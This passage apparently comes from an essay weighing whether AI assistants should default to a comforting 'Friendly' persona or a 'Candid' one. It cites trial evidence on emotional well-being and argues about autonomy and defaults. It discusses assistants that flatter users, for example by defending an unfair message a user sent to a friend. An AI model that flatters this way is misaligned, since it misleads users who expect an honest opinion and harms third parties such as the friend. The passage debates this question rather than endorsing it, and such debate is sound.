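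An assistant can be kind to somebody whose friend has let them down without calling the angry message fair. This only partly answers the objection, because the person may be too upset that night to hear the message judged, however gently the assistant does it. Waiting until morning might then be better advice than either the Friendly or the Candid persona would give.

The evidence on whether comfort helps is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial found no gain in emotional well-being over the neutral assistant and slightly lower satisfaction with social life, the opposite of what the first reader describes. But the trial measured averages, so it can't show that this reader is wrong about their own life.

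Other people are affected too. If the assistant defends an unfair message the user sent to a friend, the friend goes without an apology, and the user's autonomy is a weaker justification when the harm falls on someone else. However, people have always been free to ask loyal friends to take their side, and few would want to forbid that.

The autonomy objection is a better argument for offering a comforting persona than for making it the default. People who never opened the menu haven't chosen comfort, and they may assume, like Spool's Word users, that the company had a good reason for the setting they got. People also haven't agreed to flattery if they think they are getting an honest opinion, as many of Rathje and colleagues' participants seem to have thought. A candid default is therefore compatible with respect for autonomy, provided the menu includes an accurately labelled comforting persona.

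Keeping a comforting persona on the menu may also be prudent. The first reader warned that if careful companies refuse to provide comfort, people will get it from less scrupulous ones. A user who moves to an assistant that flatters everyone by default is harder to help than one who has switched ChatGPT to Friendly.
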